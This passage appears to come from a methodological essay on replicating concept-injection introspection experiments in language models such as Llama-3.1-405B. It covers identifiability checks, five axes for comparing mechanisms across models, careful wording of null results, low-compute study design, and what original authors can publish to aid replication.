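| Report the residual risk, the error that remains under the best available explanation | The share of replies that "the model names what the team injected" predicts wrongly |
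| Analyse identifiability | Check whether "the model notices a disturbance and guesses" fits equally well |
| Estimate uncertainty | Intervals over words, not over repeated replies |
| Test against null models | Random directions and scores for the wrong word |
| State the scope | Whether the claim is about behaviour or mechanism, and which alternatives remain |

The identifiability step adds the most here. If the team records only hits and misses, both explanations could fit the data. Recording which wrong words the model names would help separate them, because a model that guesses should favour the same few words whatever the team injects. Narrowing the set of questions can't help, because an explanation that is correct on every question is also correct on any subset. Removing questions can add explanations that fit perfectly but can't eliminate any.

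*The Dead Salmons* doesn't expect papers to include the notation, and it exempts exploratory work, which would include the pilot. A researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the workflow makes that choice visible.

### How far the finding may generalise

Trott distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism can be "the same" in two models. Each corresponds to a different claim and needs different evidence.

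| Axis | Form of the claim | Evidence from concept injection so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Parts that do X exist in all these models | Several model families report injections |
| Position | They sit at the same depth | Doubtful: about two-thirds of the way through Claude, a quarter of the way through Llama-3.1-405B |
| Development | They appear at the same point in training | In OLMo, detection appeared after preference training |
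| Relations | They connect to other parts in the same way | Known only for Gemma, where early features suppress "gate" features |
| Configuration | They occupy the same region of weight or activation space | Needs a way to compare two models' spaces |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and the other four axes as ways to strengthen or refine the claim. A single study needn't cover all five. The team's experiment measures behaviour, so it can't establish even that particular components share a function. Its pilot does show where injection works in the new model, which is relevant to the position axis.

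Trott also compared how attention to the previous token developed in different Pythia models. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between training runs of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. Curves that all rise are bound to correlate highly, but the higher correlation within a size is what we would expect if closely related models have more in common. If one model shows an effect, failing to find it in a closely related model would therefore be more informative than failing to find it in an unrelated one.

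### Wording the verdict

It is better for a team to report what it tested and which rates the result excludes than to write "does not replicate", which suggests that the original claim may be wrong.

| Too broad | Supported by the data |
| --- | --- |
| "Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B." | "With two concepts injected at layer 84, none of 400 replies was a hit, which excludes an average rate above 0.75% over these settings. Layers before 70 remain untested." |
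| "The new model cannot introspect." | "There was no hit for 59 words at layer 24 and strength 4, which excludes an average rate above 5% in that cell. The trained copy produced 12 hits in the same test." |
| "The effect is weak but real." | "Two of 59 words produced hits (95% interval 0.4% to 11.7%). This neither establishes an effect nor excludes a rate of 5%." |
| "The new model introspects." | "Eight of 59 words produced hits (95% interval 6% to 25%), and scoring for other words produced none. The test does not show that the model represents its own state." |
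| "We found no effect." | "The trained copy produced no hits either, so the experiment could not have detected the effect." |

The first sentence on the left is the title of the Llama post. The body of the post is more carefully worded, but many readers will remember only the title.

Jacopin writes that his tests did "not recover" a plan at the newline. An earlier version of his paper stated as a finding that the models improvise their rhymes, but he withdrew that claim after reviewers objected. He also classes each positive effect by the probability that the injected word reaches, which keeps readers from mistaking a large ratio for a large effect. An effect is behavioural at 0.1 or more, marginal between 0.001 and 0.1, and "logit-only" below 0.001, where the text hardly ever changes.

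### With little compute

The plan needs about 1,100 replies, including the positive control but not the training, which is affordable on a medium-sized model. bamdad's corrected runs cost around $20 for about 4,500 replies across seven models of up to 32 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-405B required a rented server with eight high-end processors, even when compressed. Unless the claim is about very large models, the money is better spent on testing a smaller one thoroughly.

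A researcher who can't do everything should first check that the injection works, by measuring the KL and running a positive control, and then spread the replies over layers and words instead of repeating the same combinations. Without the first step, a null result is uninformative however many replies are collected. The 400 replies of the main Llama sweep could have covered eight layers with 50 words each. The chance of all 50 words failing at layer 30 would have been only 0.1%, or 3% if half the replies were broken, assuming a suitable strength and the success rate that Lederman and Mahowald found at that layer.

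For a few hundred replies, reading them is more reliable than correcting an automated judge, and it takes time but no computing power. *The Dead Salmons* notes that null models based on shuffled labels or random rotations also need little or no extra computation. A replication can leave additional prompts, models and layers to another study, as long as its verdict doesn't cover them.

### What original authors can provide

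Much of the work in a replication is guessing what the original researchers did. They can prevent most of this guesswork by publishing the steering strength in a form that others can convert, such as a multiple of the vector's length together with the KL divergence it produces. Publishing results for each word would let a replicator choose easy words for a first check, and publishing them for every combination of layer and strength would show how narrow the range that works is.

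Original authors can also state which result in another model would count against their claim. If they work on a closed model, they can repeat the main experiment on an open one and release the code, which would give everyone else a positive control.

Only the company that develops a model can run some tests on it. In the comments on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a reader raised the results of *Introspection or entropy?*, which come entirely from open models. The reply was that the decisive experiment would be to run that paper's mismatch test on Claude, asking about one concept while injecting another, and that only someone at Anthropic could do this. A company can offer to run such tests for outsiders and publish the results whatever they are.
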